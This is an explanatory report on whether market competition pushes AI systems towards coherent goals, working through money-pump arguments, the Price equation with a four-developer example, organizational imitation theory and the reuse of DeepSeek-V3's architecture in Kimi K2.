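# Imitation, distillation and shared base models as limits on selection among AI systems

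## Why competition is expected to favour coherent AI systems

The selection argument holds that competition will, in the long run, make artificial intelligence (AI) systems coherent, meaning roughly that a system's choices will all serve one consistent set of goals. A system whose choices work against each other wastes resources, so rivals without that defect do better. People keep and develop those rivals, and after enough rounds of selection few inconsistent systems remain. The argument interests AI safety researchers because a capable system that steadily pursues a goal nobody intended is more dangerous than one whose choices conflict.

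The argument comes from evolutionary biology and economics, where it depends on competitors differing from one another. AI developers, however, copy a great deal. They adopt rivals' designs, train models on other models' outputs, and build many products on the same few models. How much this copying matters depends on what the argument assumes.

### Coherence and the money pump

Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one consistent set of preferences and beliefs. As a first approximation, "the system prefers A to B" can simply mean that it reliably picks A when both are available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the requirement philosophers discuss most is transitivity, which requires that an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. The simplest violation is a cycle,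 in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a job candidate whose preferences form a cycle. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She will give up $500 for one step up in rank, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she won't give up $1,000 for two steps, so she prefers C to A. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and nothing in her preferences stops the dean from repeating the trades.

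A candidate who knew about all three offers in advance would not be exploited this way. She would see that at the last offer she would pay to get A, so accepting the second swap would leave her with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she takes C and stops trading. Gustafsson closes this escape by rearranging the offers. The dean first offers to end the negotiation immediately if she pays $20 and keeps A. If she refuses, he will offer B, and if she refuses that, he will offer C. At the last offer she would choose C over A, so at the second she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A minus $20. If she values A over B by more than $20, she pays for a contract she already had. Planning ahead does not prevent this loss, and it would not prevent it for an AI system that plans well.

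Transitivity is one of four axioms that together amount to expected utility theory. The others are completeness (the agent can rank any two options), independence (mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking) and continuity (a better option stays better if the chance of something worse is small enough). An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it had given every outcome o a number u(o) and compared gambles by their average u, weighted by probability. It ranks gamble X at least as high as gamble Y exactly when Σ P_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o)·u(o), where P_X(o) is the probability of o under X. Writers who predict that AI will become coherent usually mean that it will come to choose this way. Gustafsson finds money pumps against violations of transitivity, completeness and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

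Real agents fall short of full coherence by varying amounts. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, by the economists Echenique, Lee and Shum, measures the shortfall by how much money a trader could extract from the agent. Suppose a household buys three loaves and one carton of milk in a week when loaves cost $2 and cartons $1, then one loaf and three cartons in a week when the prices are reversed. Each week it spends $7 when the other week's basket would have cost $5, so no single ranking of the two baskets explains both purchases. A trader who bought each basket when it cost $5 and sold it to the household when it cost $7 would make $4, about 29% of the household's $14 spending.

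Echenique and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on two years of grocery records from 494 households. Of these, 396 broke the consistency condition at least once, but the typical loss was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month, which errors in the recorded prices could explain. The trader in the calculation is fictional, so no one actually collected this money, and economists disagree about whether real traders would drive inconsistent consumers out of a market.

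### From losing money to losing the competition

A money pump shows that an agent with circular preferences can lose money, but not that such agents will disappear. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made that further claim in a March 2008 talk (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). He argued that markets and evolution both push agents towards rationality, because adversaries have an incentive to exploit an agent's irrationalities to take its money, and competing species have the same incentive to exploit each other's. He added that both pressures act only on flaws that some competitor is currently exploiting, a limit that later discussion tends to omit. He relied on self-improvement to remove the other flaws, expecting an AI system that could inspect its own workings to repair weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

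In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth also notes that the coherence theorems do not directly concern selection. They establish that some other strategy strictly dominates the incoherent one, meaning that it does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. From this, one expects the better strategy to win "all else equal". *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a summary of his ideas, gives the examples of a researcher who scraps some agent designs and keeps others, and of traders who thrive or go bankrupt. In both cases, the better strategy can win only if one of the designs or traders actually uses it, and the theorems show only that such a strategy is possible.

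Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. *Variation*: competing AI systems differ in how coherent they are.
2. *Advantage*: the more coherent ones do better because they are more coherent.
3. *Retention*: people, or automatic processes, keep what does better and build on it.
4. *Inheritance*: new systems resemble the systems they came from, in coherence as well as in other respects.

The list closely resembles the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet those conditions, but he expects selfishness to spread, and his word "retention" covers what the list above calls inheritance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) is closer to this report's usage. Its table of correspondences matches unequal reproduction with choosing among candidate AI models or agents based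 on evaluations. The table also has a row for Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) observes that, at least at first, people will decide which systems get computing resources and so which lineages grow. The philosopher Maarten Boudry bases an objection to Hendrycks on this point. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he grants that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but compares their development to the breeding of dogs, where the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. His objection concerns selfishness, but applied to coherence, the comparison suggests that selection will favour it in some respects and not others. Customers presumably dislike an assistant that contradicts itself, and will switch to a more consistent one if they notice. Contradictions that emerge only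 when someone compares thousands of separate conversations will not drive customers away.

### A force and not a guarantee

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gave the most careful statement of what coherence arguments can support, in a reply to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah had pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature twitching on the ground is coherent if it wants that exact series of twitches. On this view, knowing that a system is coherent does not help predict what it will do.

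Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the relevant question is how probable a behaviour is, since a pressure can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She also denied that a system is coherent just because it looks coherent from outside. Her example is a shopping assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could explain this by inventing a preference, such as a liking for saying yes to salespeople. But if the mechanism inside the assistant just weighs gym access against money differently at each step, those weightings really do conflict, and the assistant or its makers have a reason to remove the conflict.

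Grace names three ways the reason to become coherent could have effects. The agent may reform itself, its makers or their selection procedures may reform it, or coherent agents may beat incoherent ones in competition. She works out only the first. She expects the other two to be similar but says she has not thought them through. She also doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, yet many still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles.

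AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists demanding conditions for self-reform: the system must be able to detect the inconsistency, lose enough from it to make fixing it worthwhile, want to fix it, and be able to change its own preferences. Even then, the pressure may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Competition requires much less of the individual system, which need not notice anything about itself because a better rival can replace it. But there has to be a better rival, which is why copying threatens the competitive route in particular. A system with no competitors could still reform itself, or its developer could debug it.

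### Developers, models and deployed agents

AI systems can compete in at least three populations. Developers compete for customers, staff and capital. Models compete when a developer trains several candidates and releases one, or when buyers replace last year's model with a new one. Deployed agents, each a model with its own instructions, tools and memory, compete for tasks, and thousands of them may run on a single model. Selection can be strong in one population and absent in another. If coherence depends mostly on a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, then agents running on the same weights hardly differ in coherence, and competition among them will not select for it.

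The choice of population can even change which behaviour wins. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that instances of one AI lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can affect all of them at once. It adopts a model by the economists Brennan and Lo in which each individual takes action a with an inherited probability f and action b otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that a yields three successors in good conditions and none in bad ones, that b does the reverse, and that conditions are good 60% of the time. If conditions vary independently between individuals, the type that always takes a grows fastest, by a factor of 1.8 a generation. If all individuals face the same conditions, that type dies out in the first bad generation. The type with f = 0.6 then wins, growing by a factor of 1.8 in good generations and 1.2 in bad ones. Two in five of its members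 take the option with the worse odds, which seems irrational for each of them but gives the lineage the fastest long-run growth.

An experiment with deployed agents suggests that the advantage premise depends just as much on circumstances. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered copies of a successful agent's prompt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged for every token (a word or piece of a word) of output, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though mistakes earned no reward. Agents that wrote less also got more sums wrong, so error spread along with brevity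 without itself helping the agents. Selection may not explain all of the rise in the first market, because accuracy also rose to 67% in control runs that removed agents at random.

Pilgrim and colleagues measured accuracy rather than coherence, but two of their results bear on any trait. First, the agents varied enough for selection to act on them even though they all shared a base model, and selection worked without the agents ever learning the payment rule or how they had performed. Second, selection reduced the variation it acted on. In eight of the ten runs of the second market, the whole final population descended from one of the twenty founders.

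### What copying gives and takes

AI developers copy one another in three main ways. They copy the design of a rival that seems to be doing well, including its architecture, training method or product features. They copy outputs, most directly through distillation, which means training a student model on what a teacher model produces. They also share base models, which are large pretrained models that many firms use to make their own models and products.

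Imitation, distillation and shared base models all allow AI systems to inherit traits, and they allow more inheritance than biology does, since an animal cannot take up a competitor's genes halfway through life. Hendrycks expects firms with weaker designs to copy stronger ones, and he counts even the reuse of datasets and architectures as a way for one generation to shape the next. If one of ten competing developers builds a markedly more coherent system and the other nine copy it, coherence spreads through the whole field within a product cycle, without any developer going bankrupt.

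After that, however, the ten systems are alike. They all have whatever inconsistencies remained in the copied system, so none of them can lose business to another because of those inconsistencies. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, separates the two effects, but the problem is clear without it. Selection for coherence needs successors that resemble their sources and competitors that differ from one another, and the copying that produces the resemblance also reduces the differences.

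## What copying does to selection, with the Price equation

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions for natural selection:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

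He pointed out that this requires neither scarcity nor genes. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still increases its share. In the same way, one AI developer can lose share to another without either going bankrupt. Offspring could also resemble their parents through culture rather than genes.

In a later version, Lewontin required resemblance in traits rather than in reproductive success. His three conditions are not quite sufficient, although the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes him as calling them both necessary and sufficient. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives a counterexample that he credits to the philosopher Robert Brandon. Twelve individuals differ in wealth, the richest have the most offspring, and richer parents tend to have richer offspring. But some offspring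 end up poorer than their parents, by just enough that the new generation has the same distribution of wealth as the old one. Lewontin's conditions are met and the population still doesn't change, because offspring can resemble their parents closely and yet differ from them in a consistent direction. When a developer copies a rival, its next system likewise differs from its last one in a consistent direction.

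### Selection and transmission

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that counts both effects:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of some trait in each member of a population, such as the incoherence of each developer's system on a scale from 0 to 1. The symbol w is a member's success relative to the average, which Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, defines as its later share of the population divided by its earlier share. A developer that goes from 25% of the market to 40% therefore has w = 1.6. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of success and the trait, which is the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if members with more of the trait tend to do better, and negative if they tend to do worse. Δz is the change in the trait from a member to its successor, and E(w Δz) is the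 average of those changes after multiplying each by w, so that changes in a fast-growing member count for more. Cov(w, z) is the selection term and E(w Δz) is the transmission term.

In Mann's example, a shopper chooses the best of three apples, whose qualities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket, and the selection term accounts for the whole increase of 0.4. If she squeezes every apple before choosing, and squeezing lowers quality by 0.05, the apple in her basket has a quality of 0.85. The selection term is still 0.4, and the transmission term is −0.05.

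Frank (2012) derives the equation in a few lines in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. A member of the population has starting share q, later share q′ = qw, and trait z, and its successor has trait z′. The change in the mean trait is Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z turns this into (Σq′z − Σqz) + Σq′(z′ − z). Only the shares change in the first part, which equals Cov(w, z), and only the trait changes in the second, which equals E(w Δz). Nothing in the derivation depends on biology, so the equation holds for any population in which one can trace successors to their predecessors.

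Critics have called the equation a tautology, and Frank agrees that it is just the total change written in another form. It covers a single round, and predicting the next one takes further assumptions about which members of the population will succeed and what they will pass on. Frank also notes that people who apply the equation often drop the second term, which covers everything other than selection. For AI, that would remove the term in which copying appears.

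Frank also rewrites the selection term as β × Var(z). Var(z) is the variance of the trait, the average squared distance from its mean, and β is the slope of the line that best predicts success from the trait. When z is incoherence, the selection argument's variation premise requires Var(z) to be above zero, and its advantage premise requires β to be negative. If all competitors are equally incoherent, Var(z) is zero and selection cannot change the average. But β measures only an association, while the advantage premise holds that coherent systems do better because they are coherent.

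The two terms can have opposite signs. According to Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, selection often improves a trait that transmission degrades. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each of whom learned from five singers in the previous generation. In one version, learners preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot some of the complications, so songs became simpler even though selection favoured complexity throughout. In another, learners preferred simple songs and copied them without bias, and average complexity fell along almost the same curve. A trend in the average therefore does not show whether selection caused it. AI systems could become more coherent each year because developers fix contradictions in each new version,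 even if competition did not select for coherence.

### Four developers and one leader

Suppose four developers start with equal market shares, and each one's success is proportional to its system's capability. The last column of the table gives each system's incoherence if its developer also closes half the gap to the leader, D.

| Developer | Capability | Incoherence | Success (w) | Share after selection | Incoherence after copying |
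|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10% | 0.70 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.55 |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 30% | 0.35 |
| D | 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 40% | 0.60 |

Mean incoherence starts at 0.50. Multiplying each developer's success, w, by its incoherence gives 0.32, 0.40, 0.12 and 0.96, which average 0.45. Since w averages 1, the selection term is 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05. Without copying, mean incoherence falls to 0.45.

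With copying, incoherence falls by 0.10 for A and rises by 0.05 for B and 0.25 for C. Multiplying these changes by w and averaging them gives a transmission term of 0.075. This outweighs the selection term, so mean incoherence rises to 0.525. Most of the rise comes from C, which had by far the most coherent system and gave up half of that lead to resemble a more capable rival.

Copying also weakens selection in later rounds. When every developer halves its distance from the leader, the distances between developers halve too, so the variance of incoherence falls to a quarter, from 0.065 to about 0.016 if each developer counts equally. If they copy capability in the same way, the four capabilities become 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. Running selection again from equal shares then gives a selection term of about −0.010, a fifth of the original −0.05. If the followers copy D completely, all four systems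 have an incoherence of 0.6, and competition among them can no longer change it.

Copying raises or lowers mean incoherence depending on whether the leader, D, is less or more coherent than the average system after selection. Here the mean after selection is 0.45 and D's incoherence is 0.6, so if the followers close a fraction k of the gap, the mean becomes 0.45(1 − k) + 0.6k. Closing a third of the gap is enough to cancel the effect of selection. The other three systems average 0.35 after selection, so if D's incoherence were below 0.35, any amount of copying would lower the mean further. Suppose C and D exchange their values, so that the leader is also the most coherent system, with an incoherence of 0.1. Selection alone now lowers the mean from 0.50 to 0.40. Closing half the gap lowers it to 0.25, and full copying lowers it to 0.1 in a single round. With selection but no copying, the mean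 would still be about 0.13 after ten rounds.

The example assumes a single leader that everyone can identify. If the followers can't tell who leads, and all four developers instead move halfway towards the average system, mean incoherence ends up at 0.475, so copying undoes half of what selection achieved. The example also assumes that developers copy a system wholesale. If they could copy D's capability without its incoherence, the transmission term would be zero, but real imitators might carry the incoherence along with the capability. Even if they could separate the two, with shares reset, the next selection term would shrink to about −0.019, because the followers would have caught up in capability and competition would separate them less. Finally, the example assumes that no developer tries anything new. Even one developer doing so would restore some variation.

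The example also makes copying look worse by assuming that C, the most coherent developer, is fairly capable. Mean incoherence falls to 0.45 only for this reason, since coherence itself doesn't win customers in this market. If capabilities never change and nobody copies, D still takes the whole market eventually. Mean incoherence falls to about 0.44 after two rounds, then rises, passing 0.50 in the fifth and approaching 0.6. Full copying brings it to 0.6 immediately. In the example, copying does harm by removing C's coherent system from the market while C still has customers and might have improved its capability or become the developer that others copied.

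### Copying as a kind of success

Copying could itself be considered a form of selection. In Nettle's simulations, a singer's fitness is the number of learners who copy that singer, and by that measure a design succeeds when rivals adopt it. The numbers above are instead based on treating each developer's new system as the successor to that developer's previous one.

The Price equation works with either choice. Frank allows a descendant to have several ancestors, each assigned a fraction of it. If D's old system counts as half the ancestor of every new system, D's success rises from 1.6 to 2.8, and that of the other three falls by half. The selection term becomes +0.025 and the transmission term becomes zero. Mean incoherence still rises to 0.525, but selection among designs, which favoured an incoherent one, now explains the rise.

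Whether copying opposes selection or is a powerful kind of selection depends partly on how the accounting is done. The loss of variance is the same either way. After full copying, the four systems are identical, so neither sales nor further copying can select among them.

### Fisher's theorem and its limits

When z is success, or fitness, the Price equation leads to the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) quotes Fisher as saying that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* derives a simple version from the Price equation. If fitness f passes unchanged to successors, mean fitness rises each round by Var(f) divided by the mean of f, which is never negative.

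In the four-developer market, capability serves as f. Its variance is 1.25 and its mean 2.5, so selection raises mean capability by 0.5, to 3.0. Copying half the gap to D does more, raising the unweighted average to 3.25 before anyone's market share changes. Selection then adds only about 0.10 in the next round. Copying therefore spreads capability quickly, even in the case where it also spreads incoherence.

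Biologists argued for decades about what Fisher had proved, because mean fitness in real populations does not always rise. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) describes the theorem as covering only the part of the change in mean fitness that natural selection causes. That part equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the variance from summing genes' separate effects. Other changes can outweigh it. In an example from *The purpose of adaptation*, selection favours selfishness because selfish individuals do better than their neighbours, but average fitness falls because everyone then lives among more selfish neighbours.

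Fisher expected such losses. *Host–parasite coevolution* explains that he thought a deteriorating environment could erase the gains from selection, and that the evolution of other organisms was probably a more important cause of deterioration than changes in climate. For an AI developer, the other organisms are its rivals. Once the followers have copied half of D's lead, D's success relative to the average drops from 1.6 to 1.23, even though its own system hasn't changed. Fisher's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that competitors will keep getting fitter, let alone that they will become coherent, since it applies to coherence only to the extent that coherence is associated with fitness.

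### Corporations and nanodevices

In the four-developer market, selection only sorts systems that already exist. For it to build something complicated, the conditions have to persist, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they often don't. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, was answering Perry Metzger, who held that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics always produce selection pressure. Yudkowsky wanted to know how much. He listed what it takes for selection to accumulate into complex adaptations:

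- entities that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a persistent correlation between characteristics and reproduction
- accurate inheritance over many generations
- frequent replacement of a large part of the population
- many rounds in which all of this stays true

Corporations fall short as evolving populations mainly because they inherit too little from one another. They compete, sometimes found subsidiaries, and go bankrupt, but much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied into a subsidiary. If great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, the effects of selection can accumulate for at most about four generations. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population, and DNA is copied accurately enough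 to last that long. Bankruptcy does remove incompetent companies, but the survivors don't pass on whatever made them last. Yudkowsky credits the complex features of companies mostly to the people who design them, and only a little to bankruptcy.

The essayist Gwern reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Companies in the same industry differ persistently in efficiency, yet the best ones do not clone themselves and take over. Gwern attributes this to companies having variation and selection but no replication, since a division that becomes independent may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. Bankruptcy also provides very little information, because it is a single yes-or-no result after perhaps billions of decisions and does not show which of them were at fault. Selection among AI developers would have the same trouble picking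 out incoherence, because it is one of a great many properties that affect whether a company survives.

Yudkowsky's other case, the opposite of the corporation, is a molecular machine that copies itself from digital instructions. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed encrypting such instructions so that changing one bit would scramble the whole set. Inheritance would then be nearly perfect, but selection would have almost no variation to act on. Some assembly errors might still be inherited. Yudkowsky supposes that one lets a machine copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. The trait could correlate perfectly with reproduction and still barely spread, because the selection term depends on covariance, which shrinks as the differences between machines shrink.

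### Which case AI models resemble

The copies of a model that a developer runs resemble the nanodevices, because a model's weights are a file and every copy of the file is the same. Gwern contrasts software with companies in the same way, noting that anyone who has DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero can copy it indefinitely, and each copy plays as well as the original.

But nobody has built AI models to resist change. A developer can train a copy further, and the altered weights can be copied as exactly as the old ones. Further training can therefore start a new lineage, whereas a change to the encrypted machines ruins their instructions. Models have both the accurate inheritance that companies lack and the possibility of heritable variation that Yudkowsky's machines lack. How much they vary depends on what developers do.

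Inheritance is looser between one generation of models and the next. When a developer trains a new model from scratch, none of the old weights carry over, although data, code and training methods may. Training a new model is closer to a company founding a subsidiary. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that competitors can copy a company's successful idea without anything like reproduction. Another, citing Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, proposed treating the business plan as the thing that evolves. A third doubted that business plans are copied accurately enough, since people's versions of a concept differ. The same doubt applies to training methods if a rival has to reconstruct them from a published description, but much less if it obtains the code.

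*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* shows why exact copying can matter. In its model, AI systems design their own successors, and fitness can fall towards zero if each system in a line designs a worse one. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of successors just like itself, fitness converges on the highest value of any reachable design, because gains no longer disappear when a good system designs a poor successor.

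That theorem supports the selection argument's inheritance premise, but it concerns systems that preserve their own designs. In the model, AI systems do not communicate or adjust their successors in response to what others do, so a follower cannot imitate a leader. New designs also keep appearing as long as systems produce successors. By contrast, the four developers preserve D's design by giving up their own, and no new designs replace the ones they abandon.

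### What one round can do

Coherence may not need the long accumulation that Yudkowsky had in mind. Another commenter granted that his conditions might be necessary for complex structures, but replied that selection can have important effects without building any. In the commenter's first example, self-replicating machines keep copying themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If a mutation disables the circuit in one machine's descendants, they multiply without limit. This takes only one step of selection and no new structure. In the second example, space colonists use up shared resources as they expand, and a type of colonist that is very rare at the start could come to dominate the frontier without becoming more complicated.

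The reply applies to AI if some existing systems are already much more coherent than others. Pilgrim and colleagues' trading agents suggest that selection can act quickly on existing differences, since 25 rounds were enough to transform the agents' accuracy in arithmetic. In the four-developer market, customers who cared only about coherence could all switch to C in a single round and bring mean incoherence down from 0.50 to 0.1. They could not get it below 0.1, because no developer offers a more coherent system. If the followers have already copied D completely, every system has an incoherence of 0.6, so switching would not lower the mean.

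## Why organizations imitate one another, and whether AI developers do

In the four-developer market, the followers copy the leader because the example assumes they do. Real developers might insist on their own designs, or might arrive at the leader's design without looking at it. Sociologists studied why organizations imitate one another long before AI developers existed, and their theory predicts when imitation should be strongest.

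### Three routes to similarity

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) asked why organizations are so similar, at a time when most organizational theory tried to explain why they differ. Both sociologists had studied fields that started out diverse and became uniform. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, DiMaggio had studied cultural organizations in New England. In the mid-19th century, local venues offered both minstrel shows and readings from Shakespeare, but over time they standardized their programmes and separated elite from popular culture. Powell had noticed a similar change in publishing.

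The two used the word isomorphism for organizations growing alike, and they distinguished a competitive kind from an institutional kind. Competitive isomorphism comes from the market. Firms that suit the market badly fail or adjust, so the survivors share the features that it rewards. Institutional isomorphism has three routes:

- The coercive route runs through organizations with power over others, such as a government that makes all companies report their accounts in the same form.
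- The mimetic route is imitation under uncertainty. *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a blog's summary of the article, quotes the authors as saying that organizations copy others "that they perceive to be more legitimate or successful".
- The normative route runs through professions. People who took the same degrees, read the same journals and move between employers bring the same ideas about how to do the work.

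Which of these processes made a field uniform matters to the selection argument. Competitive isomorphism results from selection, so firms in a uniform field may be alike because those that differed have already failed. But imitation can make firms alike before any of them has failed, whether or not the copied feature helps.

DiMaggio and Powell thought that the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main cause of similarity among organizations. They also described the paradox that rational managers in an established field make their organizations more alike by trying to change them.

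Two of their hypotheses concern imitation directly. The less certain an organization is about which means will achieve its ends, the more it will model itself on organizations that seem successful. Ambiguous goals should have the same effect, since copying a respected organization is easier than settling a dispute about one's own purpose. They also expected fields with uncertain technology or ambiguous goals to become uniform faster. In other hypotheses, they predicted more similarity among organizations that depend on the same few suppliers or hire people with the same credentials.

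In *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (1999), Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein reviewed how articles in leading journals had used the theory, and found that researchers relied on the mimetic route far more than on the other two. Often the researchers had shown only that a practice spread from some organizations to others, which coercion or shared training could also explain. The same criticism applies to anyone who infers that one AI developer imitated another because their models are similar.

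### How companies chose their bankers

Pamela Haunschild and Anne Miner found a firmer test in how companies choose an investment bank to advise on an acquisition, a decision that many organizations face and whose results others can see. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (1997), their study of 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993, separates three kinds of imitation. Frequency imitation means copying the most common choice, here the bank that most other buyers have used. Trait imitation means copying organizations with certain features, such as large or successful ones. Outcome imitation means copying what seems to have worked for others.

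The researchers measured outcomes by the premium, the amount a buyer paid above the target company's market value. A low premium usually counts as a good result. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997) reports that companies more often chose banks associated with low premiums. But banks associated with high premiums still got some of the business. Haunschild attributed this to those banks being well known and successful.

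All three kinds of imitation occurred, each independently of the others. Companies imitated based on outcomes only when those outcomes were very conspicuous. When they were uncertain, for example about the target's value or the bank's skill, they were more likely to choose the bank that everyone else used. Uncertainty strengthened only some forms of trait and outcome imitation, and according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, it made companies less able to learn from others' results.

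An AI developer can compare designs by training small models before it commits to a large one, whereas these companies cannot try several banks on a small copy of a deal before hiring one. The study suggests that if results from the small models are clear, outcomes should have more influence on what AI developers copy, and fashion less.

### How alike leading AI models are

By DiMaggio and Powell's criteria, we should expect AI developers to imitate one another a lot. Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, writes that it is hard to tell which ingredients make a language model good, because data and training methods vary and are often poorly documented. He wondered, for example, why Alibaba's Qwen team had dropped a component called the shared expert from its Qwen3 models. Junyang Lin, one of the developers, replied that he had no straight answer, but that the team had not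 seen a significant enough improvement from it and had worried about running costs. The goals of AI development are also unclear, since there is no agreed way to measure general intelligence.

Nearly all large language models descend from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part lets the model draw on earlier tokens as it processes a new one, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Raschka finds that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and Meta's Llama 4 (2025) are still very similar in structure to OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019).

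Most large models now also use mixture-of-experts layers. These replace the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it runs 9 of the 256 experts in a layer at a time. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists more than thirty models above 100 billion parameters released from May to November 2026, all of which use mixture-of-experts layers.

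Training recipes have also grown more alike. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes combining rewards from such checks with the model's own judgements of its output. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu and Tsinghua University, describes three successive stages of reinforcement learning, the first for reasoning, the second for tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and the third general.

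Models that share this common plan still differ in many ways. Raschka's gallery shows that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 12 attention layers and 48 Mamba-2 layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back over every token. Liquid AI builds small models largely from short convolutions, which combine only neighbouring tokens. Several recent models pass each token through the same layers two or three times. Whether the field looks uniform therefore depends on whether one compares the models' broad plans or their attention layers.

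These comparisons also cover mainly models whose weights anyone can download. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the architectures of their main products. Grok 2.5 is a partial exception, since xAI used it as its flagship in 2024 and released it the following year. Raschka found its architecture fairly standard, although it uses eight large experts, an older design than DeepSeek's many small ones.

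### From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2

Kimi K2 is the best-documented case of a developer reusing a rival's design. Moonshot published this comparison in its technical report:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts the router picks per token | 8 | 8 |
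| Experts that are always active | 1 | 1 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |
| Experts sorted into groups | Yes | No |

Both models also use multi-head latent attention, a method from DeepSeek's previous model that saves memory by storing a compressed record of earlier tokens. The report calls K2's architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's and attributes the design to experiments on how performance changes with scale. A reader could conclude that Moonshot arrived at much the same design independently.

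According to Shaowei Liu, an engineer who worked on K2 at Moonshot, the company ran many experiments with variants of the architecture before training K2. None beat DeepSeek-V3's, and the best only matched it. Moonshot saw no point in choosing a worse design just to be different. K2 was also going to be much larger than earlier Moonshot models and to use Muon, a fairly new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). Both were risks, and the company did not want to add an unproven architecture to them. It therefore adopted DeepSeek-V3's whole structure and changed only the settings.

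Each change had a reason. Attention heads are attention computations that run in parallel within a layer. *Kimi K2* reports that using 128 heads instead of 64 would have increased the computation needed to run the model on a 128,000-token text by 83%. In smaller experiments, doubling the heads reduced the model's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Adding experts lowered the error without adding computation per token. It increased the data each processor had to read from memory, by about 2.5 gigabytes according to Liu, but halving the heads saved about 5 gigabytes.

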